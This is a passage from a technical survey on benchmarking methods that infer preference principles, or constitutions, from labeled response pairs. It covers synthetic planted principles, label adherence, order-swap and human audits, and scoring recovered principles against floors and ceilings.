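Reversing GPT-4o's usual choices would have matched 72% of the flipped labels, compared with 66% for the constitutions. Findeis and colleagues suggest that a few principles opposed to an LLM's preferences may bring out an "opposite persona", which then picks worse responses even on pairs that the principles don't cover. If so, some of the 66% comes from a general reversal rather than the content of the principles. The best constitution for the flipped labels favors "incorrect or nonsensical logic", which could easily cause such a reversal.

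### Settings to vary

A method that passes one synthetic test may fail a slightly harder one, so a tester should vary the difficulty. Most of the relevant settings fit into one formula for the labeler. Let $d_k$ be 1 if principle $k$ favors response A, −1 if it favors B, and 0 if it favors neither. Let $w_k$ be the principle's weight, and let $c_k$ be 1 for prompts to which the principle applies and 0 for the rest. The labeler then prefers A with probability

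$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{1}{\tau}\sum_k w_k\,c_k\,d_k\right),$$

where $\tau$ controls how random the choices are. This is the Bradley–Terry model with the planted principles as the source of the scores. The tester can change:

- The number of principles, which is the number of terms in the sum. With several principles, the test also shows whether a method finds all of them or only the most obvious.
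- Their weights, which determine how often each principle wins when two of them conflict.
- Their conditions. A labeler might want detail only in answers to technical questions, or might want it there and dislike it elsewhere, in which case $c_k$ is −1 for the other prompts.
- The share of pairs on which principles conflict.
- Coverage, the share of pairs on which a principle favors either response.
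- Label noise, either through $\tau$ or by flipping a fixed share of labels at random.
- The number of pairs.

Random flips are equally common on every pair, while a higher $\tau$ adds errors mostly on pairs where the principles nearly balance. Random flips don't depend on the weights, so testing whether a method can recover the weights requires the noise that $\tau$ controls.

Coverage is especially important for ICAI because its default 10% cutoff would exclude a planted principle with 8% coverage from the constitution, however accurate the principle is. With 15% coverage and no errors, a principle would have 15 more right votes than wrong ones per hundred pairs. That lead is only slightly bigger than the one the principle favoring overly long responses has on Chatbot Arena data.

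### How recovery falls as tests get harder

The best evidence on these settings comes from a related field, where methods explain labels on single texts instead of pairs. In *HypoBench*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025) built synthetic tasks on subjects such as college admissions and shoe sales. For each made-up applicant or customer, they chose hidden features, such as a math grade, and computed the outcome from them with a logistic regression or a small decision tree. They then turned the features into text and gave methods only the texts and outcomes.

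A method's score is the share of planted features it finds multiplied by how accurately it describes their effects, as rated by GPT-4o. The main results are for HypoGeniC, which asks an LLM for hypotheses, keeps those that predict well and generates new ones from its mistakes. With one planted feature, no noise and no irrelevant features, HypoGeniC scored 93.8% using the best of four LLMs, a version of Llama trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1.

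The same LLM's score fell to 40.0% with more label noise and to 38.3% with more irrelevant features. GPT-4o-mini had the lowest score on the easiest tasks, 75.0%, but fell to similar levels, 36.2% and 41.7%. Combining features lowered scores less consistently. Two of the LLMs did better with two-level decision trees than with one-level trees, but all four did much worse with deeper trees, where the best score was 38.8%. Scores also fell when the text only hinted at a feature instead of stating it.

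All four LLMs are old, and newer ones may well score higher. The pattern is still a reason not to judge a method on a single easy dataset like ICAI's, which has no label noise.

Liu and colleagues also varied how surprising the planted rule was. Without seeing any data, the LLMs scored over 50% on the easiest admissions and shoe-sales tasks, so they could evidently guess some of the rules, but they scored under 20% on tasks about elections and personality. When Liu and colleagues reversed the admissions rules, so that students with an F in math got in, most of the LLMs still found simple rules from the data, but average scores fell below 15% on the more complex versions. A tester should therefore include some principles that an LLM wouldn't guess, and try asking for the principles without showing any labels.

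Planting more principles can make a method worse at recovering them without hurting its predictions. Movva and colleagues tested HypotheSAEs, a method similar to WIMHF, on their Wikipedia data with five planted topics and then with fifteen. For each planted topic, they checked how well the closest reported topic picked out the same articles, using the F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect match. The average F1 fell from 0.58 to 0.47, while the AUC for predicting labels stayed at 0.84. Part of the drop may be because the ten added topics are rarer, at about 2% of articles each compared with 3% for the first five. With fifteen topics, another method, NLParam, predicted labels reasonably well (AUC 0.77) even though it recovered the topics poorly (F1 0.16).

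A principle's conditions and coverage can make it hard to find with methods that look for overall differences, such as D5 (Ruiqi Zhong and colleagues, 2023). As Xu, Liu and Ai (2026) explain in *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates*, D5 has an LLM propose differences between two groups of texts and keeps the ones that best separate the groups. It can miss a difference confined to a small subgroup, and a difference that reverses between subgroups can cancel out.

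Xu and colleagues planted both kinds of difference in summaries of US congressional bills. They scored each reported difference 1 if it matched the planted one, 0.5 if it was related and 0 otherwise. As the relevant bills became rarer in one of the two groups, the average score of the HypotheSAEs approach fell from 0.56 to 0.39, only slightly above the 0.35 scored by an LLM that read 20 texts in two arbitrary piles. At an intermediate level of rarity, the LLM with arbitrary piles scored slightly higher than HypotheSAEs, at 0.40 against 0.38. A version that compared bills within each topic and gave rare topics equal weight scored 0.73 in both cases.

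That version didn't help when the planted differences reversed after 2011. In that test, the HypotheSAEs approach scored 0.48 and the arbitrary piles scored 0.42. Allowing each feature's effect to differ between the two periods raised the score to 0.60, but this second fix had not helped with rare topics. Whether a method looks good can therefore depend on which condition the tester plants.

*Searching for What Matters* (2026) offers a wider range of conditions. Its benchmark, OpenHypBench, has 351 planted mechanisms of seven types, including effects limited to one subgroup, effects that reverse, and effects that rise and then fall. The benchmark keeps the names and typical values of real variables but generates new observations, between one and ten million per task. Because the data are tables, the benchmark can't test whether a method detects a principle in a piece of writing.

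### AllotNet's simulated population

*AllotNet* (Nowak, 2026) combined many of these settings in one simulated population. AllotNet models how people think scarce humanitarian aid should be shared. Participants in an online study choose who gets help, and the model estimates how much weight they give to each of seven ethical criteria. It doesn't have to discover or name the criteria, so its task is easier than ICAI's in that respect, but it also lacks known correct answers to check its estimates against.

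Nowak therefore wrote down a population before training the model. It has eight types of participant, each with different weights and a different amount of randomness, and five regional groups with different mixes of the types. Nowak also planted several biases, including a tendency to favor people like oneself that is weak overall but strong in a minority. In an ordinary choice, a simulated participant picks the option $a$ with the highest value of

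$$\tilde u(a) = u(a) + \tau G_a,$$

where $u(a)$ is the option's weighted score on the criteria plus any bias, and $G_a$ is random noise from a Gumbel distribution. With two options $a$ and $b$, this gives $a$ a probability of $\sigma\big((u(a)-u(b))/\tau\big)$, exactly as in the Bradley–Terry model.

The simulated participants answered through the same server code that handles real ones, so the test covered data collection as well as the model. They completed or began 5.6 million sessions and made 98 million usable choices. In one phase, a stand-in database kept running out of memory, and 260,712 attempted sessions failed.

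The model passed all sixteen checks that Nowak set in advance. It put all seven criteria in the right order. It also sorted participants into types fairly well, with an adjusted Rand index of 0.67, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It predicted 71% of choices, and the planted randomness makes a much higher figure impossible.

Some of the checks were easy to pass. One was supposed to show that a certain group of sessions gave better estimates than another, but it could pass even if that group's estimates were slightly worse. Another allowed a wider range of completion rates than the design called for, and the actual rate fell outside the design's range because of the failed phase. Nowak reports both problems.

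The model also had a big advantage because its eight components score options by weighted sums, as do the population's eight types. Real people may not fit that form. There will also be far fewer of them, since Nowak expects several thousand comparisons per group in the real study. So far the study has collected 206 responses from 12 people, all test traffic, and Nowak hasn't trained the model on real data. Outsiders can't yet check the recovery because Nowak is withholding the planted values until August 2030 to avoid influencing future participants.

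## Checking that the labels carry the planted principle

Telling a labeler to follow a principle doesn't guarantee that the labels reflect it. The principle may be irrelevant to most of the conversations, or the labeler may misapply it. In either case, even a good method will miss the principle, and the tester may wrongly blame the method.

### Kostolansky's relabeling experiment

Kostolansky's 2024 MIT thesis shows how this can happen. It uses 10,000 pairs from hh-rlhf, a public Anthropic dataset of conversations with an AI assistant. Half come from the helpfulness part of the dataset and half from the harmlessness part, where users ask for things like help with ransomware. A model relabeled 5,000 pairs by choosing the response that "a wise and helpful person" would more likely give. It relabeled the other 5,000 by choosing the less harmful response, the one more likely to come from "an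 ethical, polite, and friendly person". Kostolansky assigned the principles without regard to topic, so the harmlessness principle determined the labels for many ordinary requests for help, and the helpfulness principle determined the labels for many harmful requests.

Kostolansky's method turns each labeled pair into an embedding and groups similar embeddings into clusters. GPT-4 Turbo then reads ten pairs from a cluster and writes a principle to explain them. For this to work, the clusters have to separate pairs labeled for helpfulness from pairs labeled for harmlessness, but nearly every cluster was about half of each, whether there were two clusters or twenty and with both embedding formats Kostolansky tried.

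Kostolansky suggests two causes. One is that the principle often didn't apply to the conversation. If a user asks how to boil an egg and both responses are safe, neither is less harmful, so neither label is correct under the harmlessness principle. The other is that both principles often favored the same response, in which case the label can't show which one the model was following. Kostolansky had tried to write principles that would lead to different choices, but a polite, friendly answer is often the more helpful one too.

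This overlap limits how accurately any method could sort the pairs. Suppose the principles choose different responses on 20% of pairs. Someone who knew both principles could sort those pairs correctly but would have to guess on the other 80%, and so would get only 60% of all pairs right.

The thesis doesn't report how often either problem occurred, and the clustering method is another possible explanation. With the original human labels, clusters formed mostly around topics. Since each topic contained pairs labeled with both principles, a method that groups pairs by topic would produce half-and-half clusters even from perfect labels. So the experiment can't show whether the data or the method was at fault. Kostolansky could have learned more by having the model label every pair twice, once with each principle, and counting how often the labels differed.

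### The best possible score

Suppose a planted principle applies to 30% of pairs. The labeler follows it on 90% of those and guesses on the rest. Someone who knows the principle exactly, and also guesses where it doesn't apply, will match only 62% of the labels:

$$0.3 \times 0.9 + 0.7 \times 0.5 = 0.62.$$

In general, if the principle applies to a fraction $c$ of pairs and the labeler follows it on a fraction $a$ of those, the highest expected accuracy on new pairs is $ca + (1-c)/2$. A method that scores 61% in this example has gained 11 of the 12 percentage points available above chance, even though its score may look poor.

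The principle may still be easy to find, because it agrees with 27 labels and disagrees with only 3 per hundred pairs. A tester should compare a method's accuracy with the maximum of 62% rather than with 100%, or score the method only on the pairs to which the principle applies, where the maximum is 90%.

### When the labeler follows another principle

A labeler that doesn't guess causes a different problem. Suppose it picks the longer response whenever the planted principle doesn't apply. If length is unrelated to the planted principle, "select the longer response" matches all the labels on those pairs and half of the rest:

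$$0.7 \times 1 + 0.3 \times 0.5 = 0.85.$$

The data now contain a second principle, length, that nobody planted, and it predicts the labels much better than the planted one. A method that reports length has described the data correctly, but the tester will mark it wrong. Even a mild preference for longer responses can make length the better predictor. If the labeler picks the longer response on 70% of the pairs where the planted principle doesn't apply, length matches 64% of all labels and the planted principle matches 62%.

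Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, compare labelers in this position to judges who must use discretion because the law is unclear. They studied hh-rlhf, the dataset that Kostolansky relabeled, and concluded that it leaves labelers too much discretion.

Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, found AI judges following an unplanned principle. They told six open-weight models which of two responses was better on each of five criteria. The models were supposed to pick a response only if it was better on at least one criterion and worse on none. If each response was better on at least one criterion, they were supposed to answer that the result was undetermined. The instructions explicitly banned choosing the response that won more criteria.

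All six models correctly judged every pair that had no conflict. But on the 1,345 pairs with a conflict, they picked a winner between 9% and 81% of the time, depending on the model. Pan and colleagues then swapped the responses to see which choices depended on their order. Across the six models, the same response was picked both times in 577 cases, and it was always the one that won more criteria. The models had reasoning turned off. In a similar test with reasoning on, three models broke the rule twice in 9,720 judgments.

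Even a stronger model needs an explicit rule for handling conflicts. When GPT-6.1-sol read the responses themselves and had such a rule, it never picked a winner in 400 judgments of conflicting pairs. Without a rule, it picked one 176 times, and in 119 of those cases it didn't state the assumption it used to settle the conflict.

A tester can look for unplanned principles in the pairs where the planted one doesn't apply, because the labels there should be close to random. With 700 such pairs, a rule that favors the longer response should match about 50% of the labels, with a standard deviation of about two percentage points, so a match of 60% would strongly suggest that the labels depend on length. This only works for principles the tester thinks to check. A safer approach is to let the labeler answer "neither" and then drop those pairs or have a program choose their labels at random. Using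 different models to label and explain the data also helps, since one model's biases could otherwise affect both steps.

### Applicability and adherence

These problems call for two measurements before running any method on the data. The applicability rate, called coverage in the previous section, is the share of pairs on which the principle favors one of the responses. The adherence rate is the share of those pairs on which the label matches the response the principle favors.

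To measure applicability, we need to check both that the principle is relevant to the prompt and that it favors one response over the other. *PReMISE* (2026) provides an instruction for checking relevance, in which an LLM judges whether a response to the prompt could clearly succeed or fail by a given standard. But two responses can succeed equally well, and then the principle gives no reason to prefer either. *RLBFF* (2025) avoids this problem by building a benchmark only from pairs in which, according to human annotators, one response satisfies a principle and the other doesn't, which left 487 examples.

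Labeling instructions can hide cases where a label doesn't reflect the planted principle. The prompt in *Is Active Persona Inference Necessary for Aligning Small Models to Personal Preferences?* (2025) tells GPT-4 to imitate a person's preferences and always choose a response, picking at random if the two are equal. The resulting labels don't show whether the preference applied.

The principles that ICAI discovers often apply to few pairs. Clifford and colleagues ran it 18 times, and in 16 of those runs the median principle in the constitution applied to fewer than 10% of the training pairs. A tester can plant a broader principle, but should measure how often it applies to the actual responses.

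Adherence is harder to measure because someone has to decide which response the principle favors. Clifford and colleagues had six LLMs apply the same principles to the same pairs. Two models agreed on whether a principle applied 83% of the time on average. When both judged that it applied, they agreed on which response it favored only 72% of the time. A model agreed with its own earlier answer about 80% of the time. So a second model might find only 72% adherence even if the labeler followed its own interpretation of the principle perfectly. Many of ICAI's principles are vague, so a tester who writes a precise one should see better agreement.

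Strong reasoning doesn't remove this difficulty. Pan and colleagues gave GPT-6.1-sol their explicit rule and 23 pairs on which four human raters had all found the same conflict between helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. The model picked a winner in 16 of 45 valid judgments. In all 16, it followed the rule but disagreed with the raters about how the responses compared.

When a tester plants several principles at once, the labeler may also combine them in unexpected ways. One way to check, described in *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026), is to fit a regression that predicts a judge's overall scores from its own scores on each criterion. In that paper, the criterion scores explained from 10% of the variation in overall scores for DeepSeek-R1-32B to 74% for GPT-4o-mini. A low percentage suggests that something outside the criteria is affecting the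 overall scores, although random inconsistency would lower it too.

### Order swaps and labels computed by code

Showing the labeler each pair twice, with the responses in opposite orders, is an easy way to find unreliable labels. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) tested four AI judges on 1,200 pairs each. When they had to choose a winner, they picked the same position both times, and so different responses, on 24% to 53% of pairs. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), which allowed ties, eight judges gave inconsistent answers 31% of the time on average.

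Position affects labels most when the two responses are close in quality, according to *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026). If many labels reverse when the responses swap positions, the planted principle may therefore rarely apply. Dropping those pairs gives cleaner labels but also makes the test easier, so testers should report how many they dropped.

Consistent labels can still be wrong. Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, tested 50 judges on LLMBar, a benchmark in which the answer that looks better is worse. Even after they combined the results from both answer orders to cancel position bias, the judges matched the human labels only 46% of the time. A labeler that always prefers the more polished response would pass an order-swap test, whatever principle the tester had asked it to follow.

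For some principles, a program can assign the labels by counting words, detecting numbered lists or searching for a phrase, and it will follow the rule every time. LLMs can fail even at tasks this simple. In *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026), an OpenAI model had to check responses for banned words. It sometimes reported words that weren't there or flagged related words that weren't on the list. An audit of 18 of its verdicts that conflicted with another judge's found one of these errors in 16. The audited verdicts were all disputed, so the model's overall error rate was probably much lower.

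Code can't judge whether a response is polite or gives good advice, and it can have bugs. *JudgeSense* (2026), a benchmark for AI judges, describes a bug in its own construction. The same responses appeared in several pairs with contradictory correct answers, so a judge that reasoned correctly was marked wrong on nearly half of the preference questions. The data had passed every check in use at the time.

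### Human audits

For principles that code can't apply, people should check a sample of the labels. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Meet Dynamic Individual Preferences*, did this for their Value Conflict Dilemma dataset. GPT-4o wrote realistic decisions with two to five options and labeled each option with one side of a conflict, such as risk-taking or risk-averse. Wang and colleagues drew 200 scenarios at random and gave each annotator 25, with some overlap. The annotators judged 98.29% of the labels correct, with 97.23% agreement among themselves, and found that nearly every option fit only one side.

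These numbers are encouraging, but the task was easier than checking relabeled data because GPT-4o had written each option to fit its label, whereas relabeling uses responses written for another purpose. The annotators also saw the labels before judging them, which may have made them more likely to agree.

That effect can be large. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment in which 410 people identified themes in community conversations. In the main test, on conversations about health and vaccines in New York, the overlap between the majority's labels and GPT-4's was 40% when annotators worked alone and 81% to 87% when they saw GPT-4's suggestions first. Those themes were more subjective than most of the labels in Wang's dataset, so the same increase is unlikely there, but 98% is best treated as an upper estimate.

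Annotators should judge the pairs before seeing the planted labels. In *BenchPreS* (2026), three people labeled each example without seeing the researchers' labels, and only unanimous examples stayed in the dataset. *WhoSaidIt* (2026) showed annotators a model's answers only after they had recorded their own. For planted principles, annotators would read the principle and both responses, then choose the response it favors or say that it favors neither. This measures applicability and adherence together.

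The audit also needs enough pairs to which the principle applies. If it applies to 30% of pairs, a tester can use only about 60 pairs from a random sample of 200 to measure adherence, and an estimate of 90% could be off by eight percentage points. The tester can include more of the pairs that the labeler considered applicable, but should also include some that it didn't, to check whether it missed any to which the principle applies.

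## Scoring a recovered principle against the planted one

After confirming that the labels carry the planted principles, a tester runs the method and scores the list of English sentences it returns. Researchers can measure how well the list predicts the labels, how often each principle applies and is right, or what the list predicts on discriminating pairs. They can also compare its wording with the planted list and count the hits, misses and false alarms. The same constitution can score well on one of these measures and badly on another.

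### A worked example

Suppose a tester plants two principles in 1,000 pairs, with no labeling errors. In 800 pairs, the responses are equally polite and the more detailed one is labeled as preferred. The more detailed response is also the longer one in 720 of these pairs. In the other 200 pairs, the responses are equally detailed, the more polite one is labeled as preferred, and length is unrelated to politeness.

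Three methods each return a constitution. The first consists of "select the longer response" and the second of "select the more polite response". The third contains both planted principles and three others about recipes, which apply to none of the pairs. For each constitution, a simple program follows whichever principle applies to a pair and guesses if none does.

| Constitution | Reconstruction accuracy | Accuracy where detail and length disagree | Precision | Recall |
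|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer | 82% | 0% | 0 of 1 | 0 of 2 |
| More polite | 60% | 50% | 1 of 1 | 1 of 2 |
| More detailed, more polite, three about recipes | 100% | 100% | 2 of 5 | 2 of 2 |

Precision is the share of reported principles that are correct, and recall is the share of planted principles that the method found.

Length scores far higher than politeness on reconstruction accuracy, although nobody planted length. The mistake shows up on the 80 pairs where detail and length disagree, because length is wrong on all of them. But those pairs can't be used to judge the politeness constitution, which applies to none of them and scores 50% by guessing. A tester needs a separate set of pairs for each rival principle, chosen so that the rival and the planted principle disagree.

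Scoring each principle separately doesn't settle the matter either. Politeness covers 20% of the pairs with 100% accuracy, while length covers all of them with 82% accuracy. ICAI ranks principles by right votes minus wrong votes, so it would put length (640) above politeness (200).

High accuracy also means little when coverage is low. In one of Clifford and colleagues' runs of ICAI on AlpacaEval, the selected principles had a median accuracy of 100% on the training pairs, but their median coverage was 0.4%, or about two pairs out of 520. ICAI generates each principle to explain a particular pair, so a principle that applies to only two pairs is almost certain to be right on at least one. Average accuracy fell from 88% on the training pairs to 59% on new pairs.

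### Correct answers that nobody planted

The discovery rate that Liu and colleagues use in HypoBench is a form of recall, with no penalty for wrong hypotheses. A method could raise its score by reporting as many hypotheses as possible. Measuring precision guards against this, but a strict measure counts every principle outside the planted list as wrong, which is unfair if the labeler also follows an unplanned principle.

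*Searching for What Matters* has a good way to score reported mechanisms. For each one, its evaluator sets the relevant variables to different values in the hidden simulation and checks whether the outcome changes as claimed. A mechanism that passes counts toward precision even if it isn't on the planted list. Recall still requires a match with the list, and several reports of the same mechanism count only once. The best method had a precision of 0.47 and a recall of 0.51. Most failures came after a method had found a promising variable, so scores would have been much higher if they had measured only whether methods found the right variables.

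A tester who controls the labeler could run a similar test on preference pairs. To check a method's finding that length matters, the tester could pad a response without adding detail and see whether the label changes.

Precision also needs a baseline, because some claims are true by chance. *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects* (2026) reports an extreme case involving hypotheses about a private table of model results. Optimizing the hypotheses for an LLM judge raised its average rating from 6.63 to 8.75, while precision fell from 0.40 to 0.03. About 3% of the possible directional claims about that table are true, so the optimized hypotheses were no better than random ones. The judge rated how good a hypothesis looked, and such ratings can't replace comparing the hypothesis with the right answer.

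### Matching the wording

A method might report "prefer answers that go into greater depth" when the tester planted "select the more detailed response". The two share almost no words, so testers often ask an LLM to judge whether they mean the same thing.

Similar wording doesn't guarantee similar behavior, though. *Explaining Datasets in Words* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which introduced NLParam, scored descriptions of text topics on both. Its method returned "sports" when the right answer was "athlete", and "music" when it was "artist". Both pairs scored 0.5 for similarity of wording. But "sports" picked out almost exactly the same texts as "athlete", with an F1 of 0.98, while "music" and "artist" overlapped poorly, with an F1 of 0.37. For preference data, the equivalent check is to count how often the recovered and planted principles favor the same response.

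A tester also has to decide whether one reported principle can match two planted ones. In the same experiment, "a specific species of plant or animal" was the best match for both "plant" and "animal", so allowing multiple matches would count one broad description twice. One-to-one matching prevents this by pairing each reported principle with at most one planted principle.

*Autonomous Scientific Discovery via Iterative Meta-Reflection* (2026) applies a similar limit when an LLM judge matches claims to known patterns in nature. It also leaves obvious patterns out of the recall score. The judge agreed with manual assessment 95% of the time. The judge accepts more general versions of a pattern, so a claim about migratory insects can match a pattern about monarch butterflies. This leniency would be risky with planted principles, because "select the better response" is a more general version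 of nearly all of them.

How partial credit is counted also makes a big difference to the score. *MOOSE-Chem2* (2025) rated, from 0 to 3, how well a system recovered each component of known chemistry hypotheses. Counting every rating above 0 as a success gave a recall of 40.4%. Adding up the ratings and dividing by the maximum gave 23.0% for the same output.

### Henneking and Beger's experiment

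Henneking and Beger (2025), in *Decoding Human Preferences in Alignment*, scored the same constitutions both by their predictions and by their wording. They took five principles from Anthropic's original Constitutional AI paper and 150 pairs from the harmlessness part of hh-rlhf. For each pair, they kept the rejected response, had GPT-4o rewrite it to follow one of the principles, and used the rewrite as the preferred response. They used 100 pairs to extract constitutions and 50 to test them.

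They compared ICAI with two modified versions. ICAI often produced principles that were too specific to a single pair, such as one about engaging with the user's interest in Sahawiq, a hot sauce. The first modified version prompts for more general principles and keeps the most central one in each cluster instead of a random one. The second also groups the pairs by how their responses differ in content, style and sentiment, then proposes principles from three similar pairs at a time.

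For the prediction score, an LLM read each constitution and chose between the responses in each test pair, with the responses presented in both orders. For the wording score, a judge model rated the similarity between reported and planted principles from 1 to 10, and Henneking and Beger averaged the ratings over the best one-to-one matching. They also scored an unrelated constitution, adapted from ICAI's principles about cats, colors and ice cream.

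| Constitution | Labels reproduced | Similarity to planted constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Planted | Not measured | 5.8 |
| ICAI | 92% | 5.0 |
| First modified version | 94% | 5.0 |
| Second modified version | 93% | 5.4 |
| Unrelated | 62.5% | 2.2 |

ICAI's 92% is less impressive than it looks, because an LLM with irrelevant principles also did better than chance, at 62.5%. Henneking and Beger suspect that the LLM was reluctant to choose harmful responses, whatever its instructions. The similarity score of 5.0 on a 10-point scale is better than it seems, since the planted constitution scored only 5.8 when the judge compared it with itself.

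Henneking and Beger say this low score raises concerns about the judge. They suggest the different formats of the planted and reported principles may partly explain it, but a difference in format could lower a text's similarity to itself only if someone had reworded one copy. If the judge gives identical principles a low score, its scores are unreliable for measuring small differences between similar ones.

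The differences between the three methods are small. With 50 test pairs, the gap between 92% and 94% is a single pair. The gap between 5.0 and 5.4 is a total of two points across five principles, although Henneking and Beger call it a significant improvement. A different version also does best on each score. The planted data give good evidence that all three methods found something relevant, but very little evidence about which is best.

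Knowing the planted principles also let Henneking and Beger check an intermediate step of the second version. In each of its top five groups of three pairs, at least two pairs had the same planted principle. With five equally common principles, a random group would pass this test about half the time, and all five would pass only about 3% of the time. The grouping was therefore probably better than random, though the test was easy to pass.

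Their tests on existing preference labels used 500 pairs each. On ordinary harmlessness pairs, ICAI's constitution reproduced 60.7% of the labels, only four points more than the unrelated constitution, and neither modification helped. They also tested pairs from UltraFeedback, another public dataset, chosen because their ratings differed by at least two points. On these, ICAI reproduced 71.2% of the labels, the second modified version 76.2%, and the unrelated constitution 47.0%.

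### Floors and ceilings

The usual endpoints of a scale, such as 50% and 100% for reconstruction accuracy, can be far from the scores that a useless answer and a perfect answer would actually get. A tester should measure both. If $s$ is the method's score, its position between the measured floor and ceiling is

$$\frac{s - s_{\text{floor}}}{s_{\text{ceiling}} - s_{\text{floor}}}.$$

On Henneking and Beger's similarity scale, with 2.2 as the floor and 5.8 as the ceiling, ICAI's 5.0 is 78% of the way up. Its reconstruction score is harder to place because they didn't measure the ceiling, which is the share of labels the LLM could reproduce with the planted constitution. ICAI's 92% is 79% of the way up if that ceiling is 100%, and 94% of the way up if the ceiling is 94%.

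Giving the planted constitution to the same executor and scoring it on the same pairs sets the ceiling for reconstruction. This ceiling reflects both the executor's mistakes and the noise in the labels, so it helps separate a failure to find the principles from a failure to apply them. For example, when GPT-3.5-Turbo matched only 39% of the flipped AlpacaEval labels using GPT-4o's constitutions, testing it with a known correct constitution would have shown how much of the error came from GPT-3.5-Turbo. A method can still beat the ceiling by finding an unplanned principle that also affects the labels.

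An unrelated constitution gives a floor, which can be high. *C3AI* (2025) tested whether Llama-3-8B could pick the response that followed a given principle, using 50 handwritten examples. The model picked the intended response 90.0% of the time with the right principle and 77.1% of the time with a principle written for a different question. The second score was high mainly because many of the principles also applied to the other questions. A tester should therefore check that the unrelated constitution has nothing in common with the planted one.

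Running the executor without a constitution gives another useful baseline, which Findeis and colleagues include in their experiments. They point out that reconstruction accuracy is most informative when the principles are unrelated to, or opposed to, the LLM's own preferences.

To test the whole method rather than just the executor, the tester keeps the pairs, replaces their labels with random ones, and runs the method again. Interpretability researchers use a similar randomization test for saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that influence a network.

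With random labels, any apparent success on the training pairs is luck, and there can be a lot of it. Suppose a method tests 100 unrelated principles on 30 pairs, and every principle favors one response in each pair. For one principle, the chance of matching at least 22 of the 30 random labels is

$$\sum_{k=22}^{30}\binom{30}{k}\,0.5^{30} \approx 0.008.$$

With 100 principles, the chance that at least one reaches 73% accuracy when there is nothing to find is about 55%, so the best of them will usually score close to 73% or higher. Findeis and colleagues' synthetic datasets had 30 pairs each and no separate test pairs, so this control would have been especially useful there.

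The tester should also score the shuffled-label constitution on new pairs with the planted labels. The training labels carried no information, so any success must come from luck or from the LLM's prior assumptions about good responses. Comparing the constitution's wording with the planted list is just as useful, because an LLM that explains random choices may well propose "select the more helpful response". If the tester planted helpfulness, that guess would count as a recovery.

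A judge that compares texts should be tested on identical texts to find its ceiling and on unrelated texts to find its floor. *GenoMAS* (2025) used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to score hypotheses against known answers on a 100-point scale, and the known answer scored 85 against itself. *ShadowMiner v1* (2026) measured a floor by having OpenAI's o3 compare 103 hypotheses with papers on an unrelated topic, where any match should be a mistake. The control was imperfect, because one match linked two similar ideas about filtering retrieved documents. A second model rechecked 40 matches from the main test and disagreed with o3 about some, and without human judgments the researchers couldn't tell which model was right.

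Comparing a result with a chance floor can change how impressive it looks. Movva and colleagues compared WIMHF's features with annotators' written explanations and found that at least one of the four features active on a pair matched 60.4% of the time, compared with 33.3% for four random inactive features. The difference is large, but more than half of the matches could have occurred by chance. Human choices are too noisy to predict perfectly, so they estimated the ceiling for prediction with a fine-tuned reward model. WIMHF's features achieved 67% of that model's improvement over guessing.

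### The executor's share of the score

Clifford and colleagues argue that reconstruction accuracy measures a constitution and its executor together. They also describe two earlier roles. A discoverer proposes principles from labeled pairs, and an annotator applies each principle to each pair and votes for one response or "not applicable". In ICAI, an LLM usually fills all three roles, which makes it easy to overlook how much the executor contributes.

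In each of their 18 runs of ICAI, they selected 30 principles and applied them with five executors. They also tested their improved version, ICAI+, which drops weak principles early and rewrites borderline ones after showing an LLM some of the pairs those principles get right and wrong. The table gives the average accuracy on new pairs.

| Executor | ICAI | ICAI+ |
|---|---|---|
| LLM with the constitution in its prompt | 64.5% | 65.5% |
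| Majority vote | 60.7% | 64.6% |
| Priority vote, where the most accurate applicable principle decides | 60.1% | 62.5% |
| LightGBM, which combines many decision trees | 61.3% | 64.6% |
| Single decision tree | 58.0% | 62.3% |

If the LLM and the majority vote made their mistakes independently when applying ICAI's principles, they would agree on about 53% of pairs. Given their accuracies, they could agree on at most about 96%. They actually agreed on 73%, roughly halfway between those two figures.

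The annotator also matters, because LLMs often disagree about which response a principle favors. Rewriting the principles barely raised the agreement between two LLMs, from 72% with plain ICAI to 73% with ICAI+. One LLM agrees with itself about 80% of the time.

Elsewhere, ICAI+ raised agreement between the LLM and the majority vote from 73% to 78%, and the majority vote's accuracy by four points. The LLM's accuracy rose by only one point, within the margin of error. The new principles often include exceptions, such as preferring concrete details "except when the prompt requests brevity". An LLM executor may already have made such exceptions, which would explain why the simpler executors gained more.

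Better individual principles didn't always produce better predictions. With DeepSeek v3.1 Chat on Chatbot Arena, ICAI+ raised the principles' average coverage on new pairs from 25% to 55% and their average accuracy from 58.5% to 67.9%, but the LLM executor's accuracy fell slightly, from 63.0% to 62.7%. Principles add little to one another when they are right and wrong on the same pairs.

Changing the model that applies a principle affects accuracy more for some models than for others. In HypoBench's tests on real data, hypotheses from GPT-4o-mini gave 75.3% accuracy when the same model applied them and 64.5% when Llama did. Swapping models among the other three LLMs lowered accuracy by only 3.4 points on average. Findeis and colleagues found that a constitution for flipped AlpacaEval labels worked better with Claude models than with GPT-3.5-Turbo, though performance still dropped somewhat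 with Claude.

With human labels, nobody knows the right way to combine the principles, so a low score could come from either the constitution or the executor. Planted labels can show which is at fault, because the right combination is known. Suppose a labeler always chooses the more detailed response, even when politeness and brevity both favor the other one. If the three principles favor responses independently, this conflict will occur on a quarter of pairs. A method that reports all three principles correctly, with detail first, will score 100% with a priority vote but only 75% with a majority vote.

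The reverse mismatch can be just as bad, because a small decision tree would fail on labels from a majority vote even if every principle in the constitution were correct. Clifford and colleagues prove that a tree needs at least $2^{(d-1)/2}$ endpoints to reproduce a majority vote among $d$ principles, where $d$ is odd. For 29 principles, the minimum is 16,384 endpoints.

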